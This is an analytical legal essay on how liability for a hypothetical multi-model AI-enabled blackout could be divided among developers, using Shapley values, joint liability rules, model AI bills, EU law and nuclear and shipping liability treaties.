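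A model's but-for loss is the damage that would not have happened without it. Without Model A, the damage would have been $0.6 billion instead of $1.5 billion, so Model A's but-for loss is $0.9 billion. Model B's is also $0.9 billion, and Model C's is $0.6 billion. These add up to $2.4 billion because damage that needed two or three models counts more than once. A court could not order the developers to pay $2.4 billion for a $1.5 billion loss, so it would have to scale the figures down.

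The Shapley value, from the mathematics of cooperative games, avoids the double counting. A model's Shapley value is the damage it adds when the models join the attack one at a time, averaged over every possible order of joining.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| A, C, B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| B, A, C | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B, C, A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
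| C, A, B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| C, B, A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.37 |

Each row adds up to $1.5 billion, so the averages do too, apart from rounding. In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), the economists Samuel Ferey and Pierre Dehez apply the method to tort cases and argue that it is consistent with the principles for dividing damages in the third Restatement of Torts.

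The next table compares the methods, in billions of dollars. The last column is Model C's percentage of the total, which matters under Illinois's 25% rule.

| Method | A | B | C | C's percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Comparative fault, as in the example | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 20% |
| But-for loss, scaled down to the total | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 25% |
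| Shapley value | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 24.4% |

Scaled but-for loss and the Shapley value give nearly the same shares, but if an Illinois jury adopted them as its findings of fault, the choice of method would greatly change what Model C's developer could owe. At exactly 25%, the developer is jointly liable for the whole loss, while at 24.4% it owes $0.37 billion.

The Shapley value measures causation, not blame. In the redundant version of the attack, Model A or Model B could have caused the full blackout without the other, but both needed Model C's plan. The Shapley shares would be $1 billion for Model C and $0.25 billion each for the two models that carried out the attacks. Few jurors would accept that if Model C had only answered planning questions. A weighted version can give a larger share to a party that was more at fault, but someone has to choose the weights.

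The calculation also leaves out the attacker. Adding the attacker as a fourth party, without whom no damage occurs, gives the attacker a share of $0.59 billion, Models A and B $0.34 billion each, and Model C $0.23 billion. The attacker's share is 39% of the loss, about half the 80% that the judges in *Roseboro* thought right for the robbers. For these reasons, the Shapley value would be more useful as evidence of each model's causal role than as a replacement for a jury's judgment about fault.

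### Where the figures could come from

Of the seven damage figures, only the $1.5 billion measures damage that happened. The other six are estimates of what the damage would have been with fewer models.

Some of the evidence could come from the developers' records and from the power company, whose engineers could estimate how far a smaller attack would have spread. Investigators could also rebuild the network in a test environment and repeat the attack several times without one of the models. Developers' pre-release tests would be less useful, because they measure a model's effect on general tasks, not on this network. The experts need a separate estimate for each combination of models, which means seven estimates for three models and 1,023 for ten.

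Errors in the estimates would be expensive. If Models A and B could have done $1.2 billion of damage together instead of $0.9 billion, Model C's Shapley share would fall from $0.37 billion to $0.27 billion. Opposing experts could easily disagree by $0.3 billion about the damage A and B could have done, since nobody would have seen an attack by only those two models.

*Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, would improve the evidence by requiring developers to keep logs of their models' behavior for at least six years after release. If a developer could not produce them, the court could assume that the logs would have hurt its case. Model B's developer could no longer benefit from deleting its logs after 30 days. But the rule would not create logs of what an attacker did with a private copy of Model C.

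### When one developer cannot pay

The table uses the Shapley shares to show who would bear the $1.5 billion of property damage if Model C's developer were bankrupt and the attacker had no money.

| | A's developer pays | B's developer pays | Victims are short by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Several liability among the developers | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Several liability, with half the fault on the attacker | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.93 |

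Under joint and several liability, the victims could collect everything from Model A's developer, which would then have to recover $0.75 billion from Model B's developer. The two would split the missing $0.37 billion equally because their shares are equal. The *Amount of Contribution* section of Illinois's contribution statute provides for this kind of split when one party's share is uncollectable. California courts also divide a bankrupt party's share among those who can pay.

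The first row of the table applies to property damage in California and New York. It also applies in Illinois if the attacker is not in the case, since the developers of Models A and B each have more than 25% of the fault. If one of them brings a contribution claim against the attacker in Illinois and the jury assigns the attacker half of the fault, both developers fall below 25% and the third row applies to any physical damage. This could cost the victims $0.93 billion if the attacker has no money.

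A cheap settlement differs from a bankruptcy because the Illinois Supreme Court does not treat a settling party's obligation as uncollectable, according to Justia's summary of *Roberts v. Alexandria* (2021). If Model C's developer settled for $50 million and the victims collected the remaining $1.45 billion from Model A's developer, Model B's developer would have to contribute only its own $0.57 billion. Model A's developer would be left paying $0.88 billion, which is more than it would pay if Model C's developer had gone bankrupt.

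Critics of joint liability object that it makes rich companies pay for other people's wrongs. Silverman gives the example of a car accident with $1 million in damages for pain and suffering. One defendant is 1% at fault and well insured, while the other is 99% at fault and has only $100,000 of coverage. The first defendant has to pay $900,000. A leading AI developer could face the same problem on a much larger scale.

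California's highest court has answered that a party at fault should bear the risk of someone else's bankruptcy before an innocent victim does. A party with a small share of the fault may also have been able to prevent a larger share of the harm. Model A's share is $0.57 billion, but the damage would have been $0.9 billion lower without Model A. The objection is still persuasive when a defendant has 1% of the fault. A minimum percentage like the one in Illinois is a reasonable response, provided that defendants cannot get below it by blaming an attacker who will never pay.

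Developers could also object that they can't control which models an attacker combines with theirs. A builder can check a subcontractor's finances before hiring it, but Model A's developer never chose to work with Model C's developer. This weakens the claim that joint liability encourages companies to supervise each other. But the victims had even less choice, and Model A's developer can still make its own model harder to misuse.

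Joint liability can improve that incentive. Suppose a $700 million safeguard would have kept Model A out of the attack and reduced the damage by $900 million. Model A's developer would save money by leaving the safeguard out if it expected to pay only its $570 million share, but the safeguard would be worth buying if the developer expected to pay $750 million because Model C's developer was bankrupt. This improvement is partly luck, since it depends on another developer's finances.

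### Whether the ARCH Act reaches unrelated developers

The ARCH Act, the Future of Life Institute's other model bill, would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm even without proof of fault. It was written with several developers in mind, but mainly ones that had worked on the same model.

The Future of Life Institute's proposal would make all frontier developers in a model's "chain of development" jointly and severally liable. The chain includes companies that trained the original model, made significant improvements to it or released its weights. It also includes the developer of any model from which the harmful one was distilled. If Model C were trained on Model A's outputs, Model A's developer could be liable for what Model C did, perhaps even if nobody had asked its permission. The definition's only exception is for contributions too remote for a reasonable jury to treat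 as a legal cause.

In the hypothetical attack, however, the three models have separate chains of developers. Model B's developer did not design, train, modify or release Model A. It may have helped Model A succeed, but the definition covers only a company's work on the model or its predecessors. The joint liability clause therefore probably does not cover unrelated developers whose models an attacker used in the same attack.

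The victims might still be able to hold each developer liable separately. Another clause makes a frontier developer strictly liable for "all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier AI model". If Models A and B each caused the whole blackout, each developer could owe the whole loss, and ordinary tort law would treat the developers as jointly liable because the harm is indivisible. But a developer could argue that because the bill provides for joint liability only within one chain, its drafters must have meant to exclude other combinations. The institute could settle this by making developers jointly liable whenever their models contribute to the same indivisible harm.

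Model C's developer would not be liable under the bill. Model C might qualify as a frontier *model*, which the bill defines by capabilities, but a frontier *developer* must have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The victims could still sue Model C's developer for negligence, because the bill preserves other claims.

The bill's rule for contribution refers only to "other responsible developers", so a developer could not use the bill to recover anything from the attacker, although it could try under ordinary law. Developers would share the cost according to how much each contributed to the model's abilities and deployment, and how close its actions were to the harm. Closeness would probably increase the share paid by Model A's developer, since Model A carried out the attack, whereas the Shapley value gives Models A and B the same share.

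Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability as the main basis for claims against AI developers, partly because negligence accounts better for a risky activity's benefits to other people. On that view, a developer that took every reasonable precaution with a very useful model should not have to pay for the whole blackout. The institute replies in the bill's findings that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk, and that victims cannot absorb or insure against losses of this size. Under strict liability, victims also don't have to prove what each developer should have done differently, which is harder when several models were involved.

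### Open-weight models and the five-year rule

Under the ARCH Act, frontier developers that release a model's weights are strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or derivative, if the harm occurs within five years of release. If a company released the weights on March 1, 2027, the rule would cover an attack in February 2032 but not one in April 2032. The bill separately gives victims six years to sue, starting when they discovered the injury or should have.

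A time limit makes some sense because the developer cannot recall old copies, and after five years newer models will usually be more capable. But an old model can still be dangerous when combined with a new one. If the attack in April 2032 used the 2027 model for a step that newer models refused, the old model might have been necessary.

The bill also leaves unclear whether the five-year rule limits liability. It does not state that developers of open-weight models are liable *only* for five years, and its general strict liability clause has no time limit. Victims of the 2032 attack could argue that the general clause still applied. The developer would answer that this reading makes the five-year period pointless, and would probably have the better argument. The drafters should make the limit explicit and define "high-capability AI model", a term the rule uses but the bill never defines.

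### Defective models and affiliated companies

The institute's product liability bill reaches more companies than the ARCH Act but requires proof that a model was defective. Tsalidis would make developers, distributors and deployers in a defective model's "value chain" jointly and severally liable, "to the extent" that their conduct was a legal cause of the harm. A developer might argue that those words make it liable only for its own share, although that reading would defeat the purpose of joint liability.

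Each value chain again covers a single model. Oddly, the attacker would be in all three chains, because the bill defines a deployer as anyone who uses a model, including for their own purposes. Under the bill, the developers of Models A and B could both seek contribution from the attacker, but apparently not from each other.

The bill would make it harder for the developer of an open-weight model to blame whoever modified it. To escape liability, the developer would have to prove that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. This defense would not cover changes that the developer should have known the release would make possible. Since people routinely remove safeguards from open-weight models, the attacker's changes to Model C would probably not excuse its developer. The bill could also cover that developer despite the model's size, because it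 defines a frontier developer as anyone who develops a sufficiently capable model, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it.

SB 1047's rule on affiliated companies would have mattered if, for example, Model B's developer had set up a company with almost no money to release Model C. To make the two companies jointly liable, California would have had to prove that they had structured themselves purposely and unreasonably to limit liability, and that this structure would prevent the state from recovering penalties or damages. The ARCH Act would not require proof of such a purpose. It treats companies under common control as frontier developers if the control extends to daily decisions about AI development.

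### Sharing the unpaid part across the industry

Joint liability cannot help if the liable companies together have too little money. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that the rest of the industry cover whatever a frontier company cannot pay after a catastrophe. The proposal is based on state funds that insurers pay into so that policyholders are still paid if an insurer fails. Friedman notes that Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion of damage, compared with $1.5 billion in the hypothetical attack.

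Each company's contribution would depend on its riskiness, which regulators could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. Suppose the scheme covered Model C's unpaid $0.37 billion, and the industry had four other companies with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the total risk. The first two developed Models A and B, and the other two had nothing to do with the attack.

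| | Own share | Contribution to Model C's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's developer | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Model B's developer | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| Uninvolved company with 20% of the risk | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Uninvolved company with 10% of the risk | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The example requires two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that Model C's developer belongs to the scheme, which is for frontier companies and might not include one that small. The second is that the scheme overrides ordinary joint liability, under which the developers of Models A and B would pay the missing amount before the rest of the industry owed anything. Friedman leaves the basic rules of liability to other law, so a legislature would have to decide whether joint liability or the scheme applied first. It would be fairer to make the companies that contributed to the attack pay first and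 to reserve the industry's money for losses they cannot cover.

One objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when others will pay for them. Friedman's main answer is to make a company exhaust its own money before the others contribute. But letting a company fail might stop valuable safety research or hand its technology to a less careful buyer, so Friedman considers other triggers for the contributions, such as a fixed dollar amount. The industry's payments could be a loan that the failing company repays over time. Friedman also points out that moral hazard already exists, since victims bear the cost when a company cannot pay for a catastrophe.

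Friedman hopes that shared costs would make companies monitor each other and share safety tools. The suggested formula does little to encourage this because it uses computing power and revenue, which measure a company's size better than its caution. A careless company would pay the same as a careful one of equal size. The scheme would work better if contributions also depended on independent audits, such as those Illinois will require of large developers from 2028.

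Insurance could spread the cost. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that insurers can compensate victims before anyone has settled which of several companies was at fault. The insurers could argue about each one's share afterwards. For very large disasters, though, Tran expects private insurance to need government support.

### The European rule on shared damage

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers unrelated developers more clearly than the ARCH Act does. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. If several companies are liable under the Directive for the same damage, the victim can hold them jointly and severally liable, even if they did not work on the same model.

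Under the Directive, an attacker's involvement does not reduce what a company owes the victim if a defect in the company's product also caused the damage. So in Europe, unlike in Illinois, the developers of Models A and B could not use the attacker's fault to reduce their liability. The victims would have to prove that the models were defective, although the Directive lets courts presume this in some cases. Tran sees the reform as a response to victims' difficulty in proving claims about AI.

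The Directive would still leave most of the $1.5 billion unpaid. It compensates individuals and excludes property used only for professional purposes, so a power company could not claim under it for ruined equipment. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. That might protect the developer of Model C if it was a university group, but probably not if it was a company that published the model to attract paying customers.

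### Damages and the harm threshold

Joint and several liability is weak support for the total-harm reading of the AI laws, even though it can make each developer liable for the whole $1.5 billion. Its main function is to decide who bears the loss when a liable party cannot pay, and a duty to report involves no unpaid share. It also comes with contribution claims, which divide the loss, and a developer could cite those just as easily to support the share reading.

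If the harm threshold followed the rules on damages, whether it was met would depend on facts unrelated to how dangerous the attack was. In Illinois, Model A's developer could owe $1.5 billion if nobody sued the attacker, which is above the $1 billion threshold, but only $0.28 billion for the same damage to the same victims if someone did. Under joint liability, the amount the developer finally had to pay could also rise from $0.57 billion to $1.5 billion because the other two developers went bankrupt a year later.

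Percentages of fault would also come too late to determine whether a developer must report an incident. New York and Illinois give a developer 72 hours to report, while a jury might take years to set those percentages. The argument for counting the total harm therefore has to rest on the wording and purpose of the AI laws. Model A's developer could report within days an incident with 64 casualties and $1.5 billion of damage, and still argue at trial that it owes only $0.57 billion.

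## How nuclear and shipping law treat incidents with several operators

Some older liability regimes, unlike the state AI laws, have a written rule for a single incident with several responsible operators. Three treaties use almost the same rule for nuclear accidents, oil spills from tankers, and accidents with hazardous cargo at sea. Each makes the operator of the nuclear installation or the owner of the ship liable without proof of fault, usually up to a financial limit.

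### The three texts

The oldest version of this rule is in article II of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* (1963). When several operators are liable for nuclear damage, the convention makes them jointly and severally liable "in so far as the damage attributable to each operator is not reasonably separable".

Article IV of the 1992 oil pollution convention makes the owners of "all the ships concerned" jointly and severally liable for pollution damage "which is not reasonably separable". The convention's text appears in IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025), a collection from the intergovernmental bodies that compensate victims of tanker spills. Article 8 of the *2010 HNS Convention* (2018), which covers hazardous and noxious substances, uses the same phrase.

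The liability limits in the shipping treaties are in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account. One SDR was worth about $1.37 in May 2020.

| | Nuclear damage | Oil spills | Hazardous cargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the rule applies | several operators are liable for the damage | an incident involves two or more ships | an incident involves two or more ships, each carrying hazardous cargo |
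| Limit for each operator | set by the state, if it wants one, above a minimum | 4.51 to 89.77 million SDR, by the ship's size | 10 to 115 million SDR, by the ship's size and type of cargo |
| Defense that a third party caused all the damage on purpose | no | yes | yes |

None of the treaties defines "reasonably separable" or specifies who has to prove the point.

The 1969 version of the oil rule, in the Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide's copy, applied only when oil had escaped "from two or more ships". If two tankers collided and only one leaked, the rule did not cover the other's owner. The 1992 version requires only an incident involving both ships, so on its face it also covers the owner of the tanker that lost no oil.

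The narrow and broad readings of the AI laws differ in a similar way. The 1969 text required each ship to release oil, much as the narrow reading requires each developer's own model to do a listed act. A legislature that preferred the broad reading could adopt it with a similarly short amendment, changing "a frontier model" to "any developer's frontier model" where the definition describes the listed acts.

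The 1992 convention still has a boundary like the one that excludes Model C, because it defines a ship as a vessel built or adapted to carry oil in bulk as cargo. If a container ship hits a tanker, only the tanker's owner is liable under the convention, though that owner can then try to recover money from the container ship's owner under ordinary law.

### How the rule works

Suppose two tankers of 30,000 and 100,000 tons collide. Oil from the smaller one pollutes a harbor, which costs 5 million SDR to clean. Oil from both mixes along a coast and does another 90 million SDR of damage.

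1. The convention sets each owner's limit at 4.51 million SDR for the first 5,000 tons and 631 SDR for each further ton. The smaller tanker's limit is 20.3 million SDR and the larger one's is 64.5 million.
2. The harbor damage is separable, so the smaller tanker's owner alone owes the 5 million.
3. The coastal damage is not separable, so victims can claim the 90 million from either owner.
4. Each owner stops paying at its own limit. The smaller tanker's owner has 15.3 million left after paying for the harbor, so the two owners can pay 79.7 million for the coast. The victims are still short by 10.3 million.
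5. A separate fund pays the missing amount. It covers up to 203 million SDR per incident, including what the owners have paid.

A shipowner loses the limit on liability if the damage resulted from the owner's personal act, done intentionally or recklessly with knowledge that damage would probably result.

Nuclear law follows the same order, and the total available is normally the sum of the operators' limits. But if an accident happens during transport, when several operators' material is in the same vehicle or temporary store, the total cannot exceed the highest single limit. Two operators with limits of $400 million and $300 million would then owe at most $400 million together, instead of $700 million.

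Jointly liable operators can afterwards recover money from one another. The International Atomic Energy Agency's commentary, *The 1997 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*, explains that ordinary law governs this recovery. Article X of the Vienna Convention, which allows recourse only under a written contract or against a person who caused the accident on purpose, therefore mainly protects outsiders such as suppliers.

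### Several installations of one operator

When one incident involves several installations belonging to the same operator, the Vienna Convention makes the operator liable for each installation up to that installation's limit. A company with two reactors, each with a $400 million limit, could owe up to $800 million. But if both reactors are on the same site, the state may treat them as a single installation, which reduces the maximum to $400 million.

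A similar rule for AI would matter if one company had made both Model A and Model B. Under the per-model version of the share reading, a company can stay below the harm threshold by splitting a task among its own models. Under the nuclear rule, by contrast, each additional installation raises the operator's maximum liability.

Models are harder to count than reactors, though, because a company may run thousands of copies of one model and sell several slightly different versions of it. A separate limit for every copy would make the limits meaningless, while one limit for everything a company runs would extend the same-site exception to its whole business. A workable compromise would be one limit for each model that requires its own transparency report.

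### The rule applied to the invented attack

The $1.5 billion of damage in the original attack is not separable under either the treaties' test or domestic tort law. An economist might attribute $0.57 billion of it to Model B, but that would not make the damage separable, because the figure does not identify any machine that only Model B damaged. A developer could reply that the nuclear text refers to damage "attributable" to each operator, which might include a percentage. But if percentages were enough, nearly all damage would be separable and the joint rule would almost never apply.

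Now suppose that $0.1 billion of the $1.5 billion was for files that Model B alone wiped at a contractor during the preparatory work, and that a law limited the liability of the developers of Models A, B and C to $0.8 billion, $0.5 billion and $0.2 billion. Model B's developer alone would owe the $0.1 billion, leaving $0.4 billion of its limit for the blackout. The three developers could then pay exactly the remaining $1.4 billion.

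The table shows how easily that result could change. Amounts are in billions of dollars and are based on the assumption that the developers of Models A and B can pay whatever they owe.

| | Victims receive | Victims are short by |
|---|---|---|
| All three developers pay | 1.5 | 0 |
| Model C's developer pays nothing | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Model C's developer pays nothing, but there are no limits | 1.5 | 0 |
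| The highest single limit applies to the total, as in nuclear transport | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Under joint liability, victims can recover a missing defendant's share from the other defendants, but only up to those defendants' liability limits. If a legislature copied the treaties' limits without adding a backup fund, victims would lose part of that protection.

An AI liability law would also have to decide whether a third party's attack excuses the developer. The two shipping treaties excuse an owner if a third party "wholly caused" the damage by an act intended to cause damage. AI developers would raise the same defense after almost any deliberate attack. It should fail when a model contributed substantially to the damage, because the attacker would not have "wholly caused" it, but the victims might have to spend years proving that. Nuclear operators have no such defense. According to the IAEA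 commentary, a third person's intervening act does not excuse them, whether or not they could have foreseen it. The nuclear rule suits AI better, because misuse is one of the main risks such a law would address.

### Channelling liability to one party

Nuclear law also channels liability, directing all claims to the operator and protecting everyone else from them. If a defective pump causes an accident, the victims can claim from the operator of the plant but not from the pump's manufacturer. According to the IAEA, this is done to avoid complicated lawsuits over who was legally responsible, and to spare builders and suppliers from insuring against the same accident, so that insurers can concentrate their limited capacity on the operator.

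The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 has a similar effect. Victims can still sue a supplier, but the operator's financial protection covers anyone who is liable. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of other reactors must also contribute, up to a fixed amount for each reactor.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes similar rules for AI. Developers of frontier models would have strict, exclusive and limited liability for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, and would have to insure against it. Trout wants the limit to be well above what a developer could pay from its own money, but doubts that a limit far above $200 billion would make developers more careful. Trout expects that it would mainly make them scale back their activity.

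The ARCH Act, from the Future of Life Institute, has a weaker form of channelling. It exempts unaffiliated cloud providers, companies that build products on a model, and ordinary users from its strict liability, but victims can still sue them under other laws. It also voids contracts that would make any of them reimburse a frontier developer. Nuclear law, by contrast, lets an operator recover from a supplier if a written contract provides for it.

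Channelling makes an operator liable instead of its suppliers, but it does not settle which of several operators is liable. Trout's proposal has no rule for that choice among developers. The simplest solution would be to channel claims about each model to its developer, then apply the treaties' joint rule among the developers. The cloud company that hosted Model A would be protected, but the developers of Models A and B could each be liable for the other's part in the attack. Each would need enough insurance in case it was the only one able to pay.

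A legislature could instead channel the whole loss to one developer, such as the one whose model carried out the attack. With compulsory insurance and a limit as high as Trout suggests, the victims would still receive the full $1.5 billion. But Model B's developer would have much less financial reason to prevent its model from doing preparatory work. The rule would also fail to single out one developer in the redundant version, where Models A and B both attacked.

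Under nuclear transport law, the sender is liable until the receiver accepts liability in a written contract or, without such a contract, takes charge of the material. This rule would not support an argument by Model B's developer that responsibility for its model's code passed to Model A's developer when the attacker gave the code to Model A. A nuclear operator agrees to receive a shipment, while Model A's developer never agreed to receive the code and probably didn't know where it came from.

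Insurance may be a better way to avoid lawsuits between developers. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) favors having one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, cover a few major AI developers for catastrophic risks. If it insured the developers of both Models A and B, it could divide the cost between them through premiums instead of arguing with a rival insurer. Such a mutual might well leave out Model C's developer.

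### Operators that nobody can reach

The treaties work partly because ships and reactors are hard to hide. A nuclear operator is a company the state has designated. A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil must have insurance and a certificate to prove it, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. According to an explanatory note from IOPC Funds (2025), even tankers from countries outside the convention need the certificate in the ports of member states.

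AI developers have no equivalent system. New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to register contacts, but none of the three state laws requires insurance. Insurers may also be reluctant to cover AI developers. Trout (2026) reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that some have started to exclude AI risks from their policies.

It is less clear who the operator of an open-weight model is. The person running a copy of Model C decides what it does, so that person resembles a reactor's operator more closely than the developer does. The developer is more like a company that builds a reactor and hands it over. If a legislature copied nuclear channelling literally, claims about Model C would go to the attacker and the developer would be protected. Trout's version avoids this by making the developer liable, but a developer that has closed or is in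 another country may still be unreachable.

Nuclear law is more helpful on theft. An operator can remain liable for material stolen from its installation, and claims expire no later than 20 years after the theft. A similar rule would suit the stolen weights of a closed model, although 20 years is probably too long for a technology that changes quickly. The ARCH Act's five-year period for published weights seems closer to a model's useful life.

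The oil regime also covers spills from unidentified ships. Under the *International Convention on the Establishment of an International Fund*, a claimant has to prove that the damage resulted from an incident involving "one or more ships", but does not have to name the ship. An AI fund could likewise pay victims who proved that some model was involved, even if nobody could identify which one. Friedman's proposal to share unpaid losses across the industry would not cover this case, because it applies only after a court has found a particular company liable.

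Such a fund would need far more money than the one for oil. By 2025, the IOPC Funds had paid about $1 billion for nearly 160 incidents, which is less than the property damage in the invented attack. Even the highest level of oil compensation, 750 million SDR, was worth only about $1.03 billion at the May 2020 exchange rate. Companies that receive large amounts of oil pay for the funds, so a legislature could consider charging large commercial users of AI as well as developers. In a companion paper on uninsurable risks, Trout (2024) looks to the government as the insurer of last resort. The Vienna Convention already gives the state a limited version of that role by requiring the state to pay valid claims, up to the operator's liability limit, if the insurance falls short.

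### Drafting ideas for the AI laws

Like domestic rules on damages, the treaties' rules are a poor guide to who should report an incident. Channelling reports to one developer would be a mistake, because the state would not learn what the others knew. The treaties' separate limits also do not support the share reading, because a limit caps what an operator pays and does not determine how much harm counts. For example, a shipowner whose share of a spill is below its limit is still jointly liable for the damage that cannot be separated.

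The separability test is more useful, because both kinds of law require working out which harm came from which source. A legislature could add one sentence to the definition of catastrophic risk: "Harm that is not reasonably separable counts in full for each frontier developer whose conduct materially contributed to it." This would write the total-harm reading into the law but still let the developers in the two-hospital example leave out casualties their models did not contribute to. The developer should have to prove that harm is separable, since it has the records. It should also have to report on time, even if it hasn't finished the analysis.

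A second useful clause deals with causes the law doesn't cover. Under the Vienna Convention, if a nuclear incident and some other event jointly cause damage, the non-nuclear damage counts as nuclear damage unless it is reasonably separable. The 2010 HNS Convention has a similar rule for hazardous cargo. In an AI law, such a clause would prevent Model A's developer from excluding part of the harm on the ground that it came from Model C, which is too small to be a frontier model.

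The treaties also define "incident", which the AI laws do not. All three treat a "series of occurrences having the same origin" as one incident. The IAEA's example is a release of radiation that stops and starts again but has a single cause. By the same logic, two blackouts three days apart would be one incident if the attacker caused both through the same break-in.

For AI, however, the definition would need to specify what counts as an origin. If ten unrelated criminals exploited the same flaw in Model A to commit frauds of $200 million each, the flaw could be the common origin, and the frauds would count as one incident with $2 billion in losses. A legislature that wanted to keep the current focus on single events could define the origin as one attack or one malfunction and state that a shared weakness in a model is not enough.
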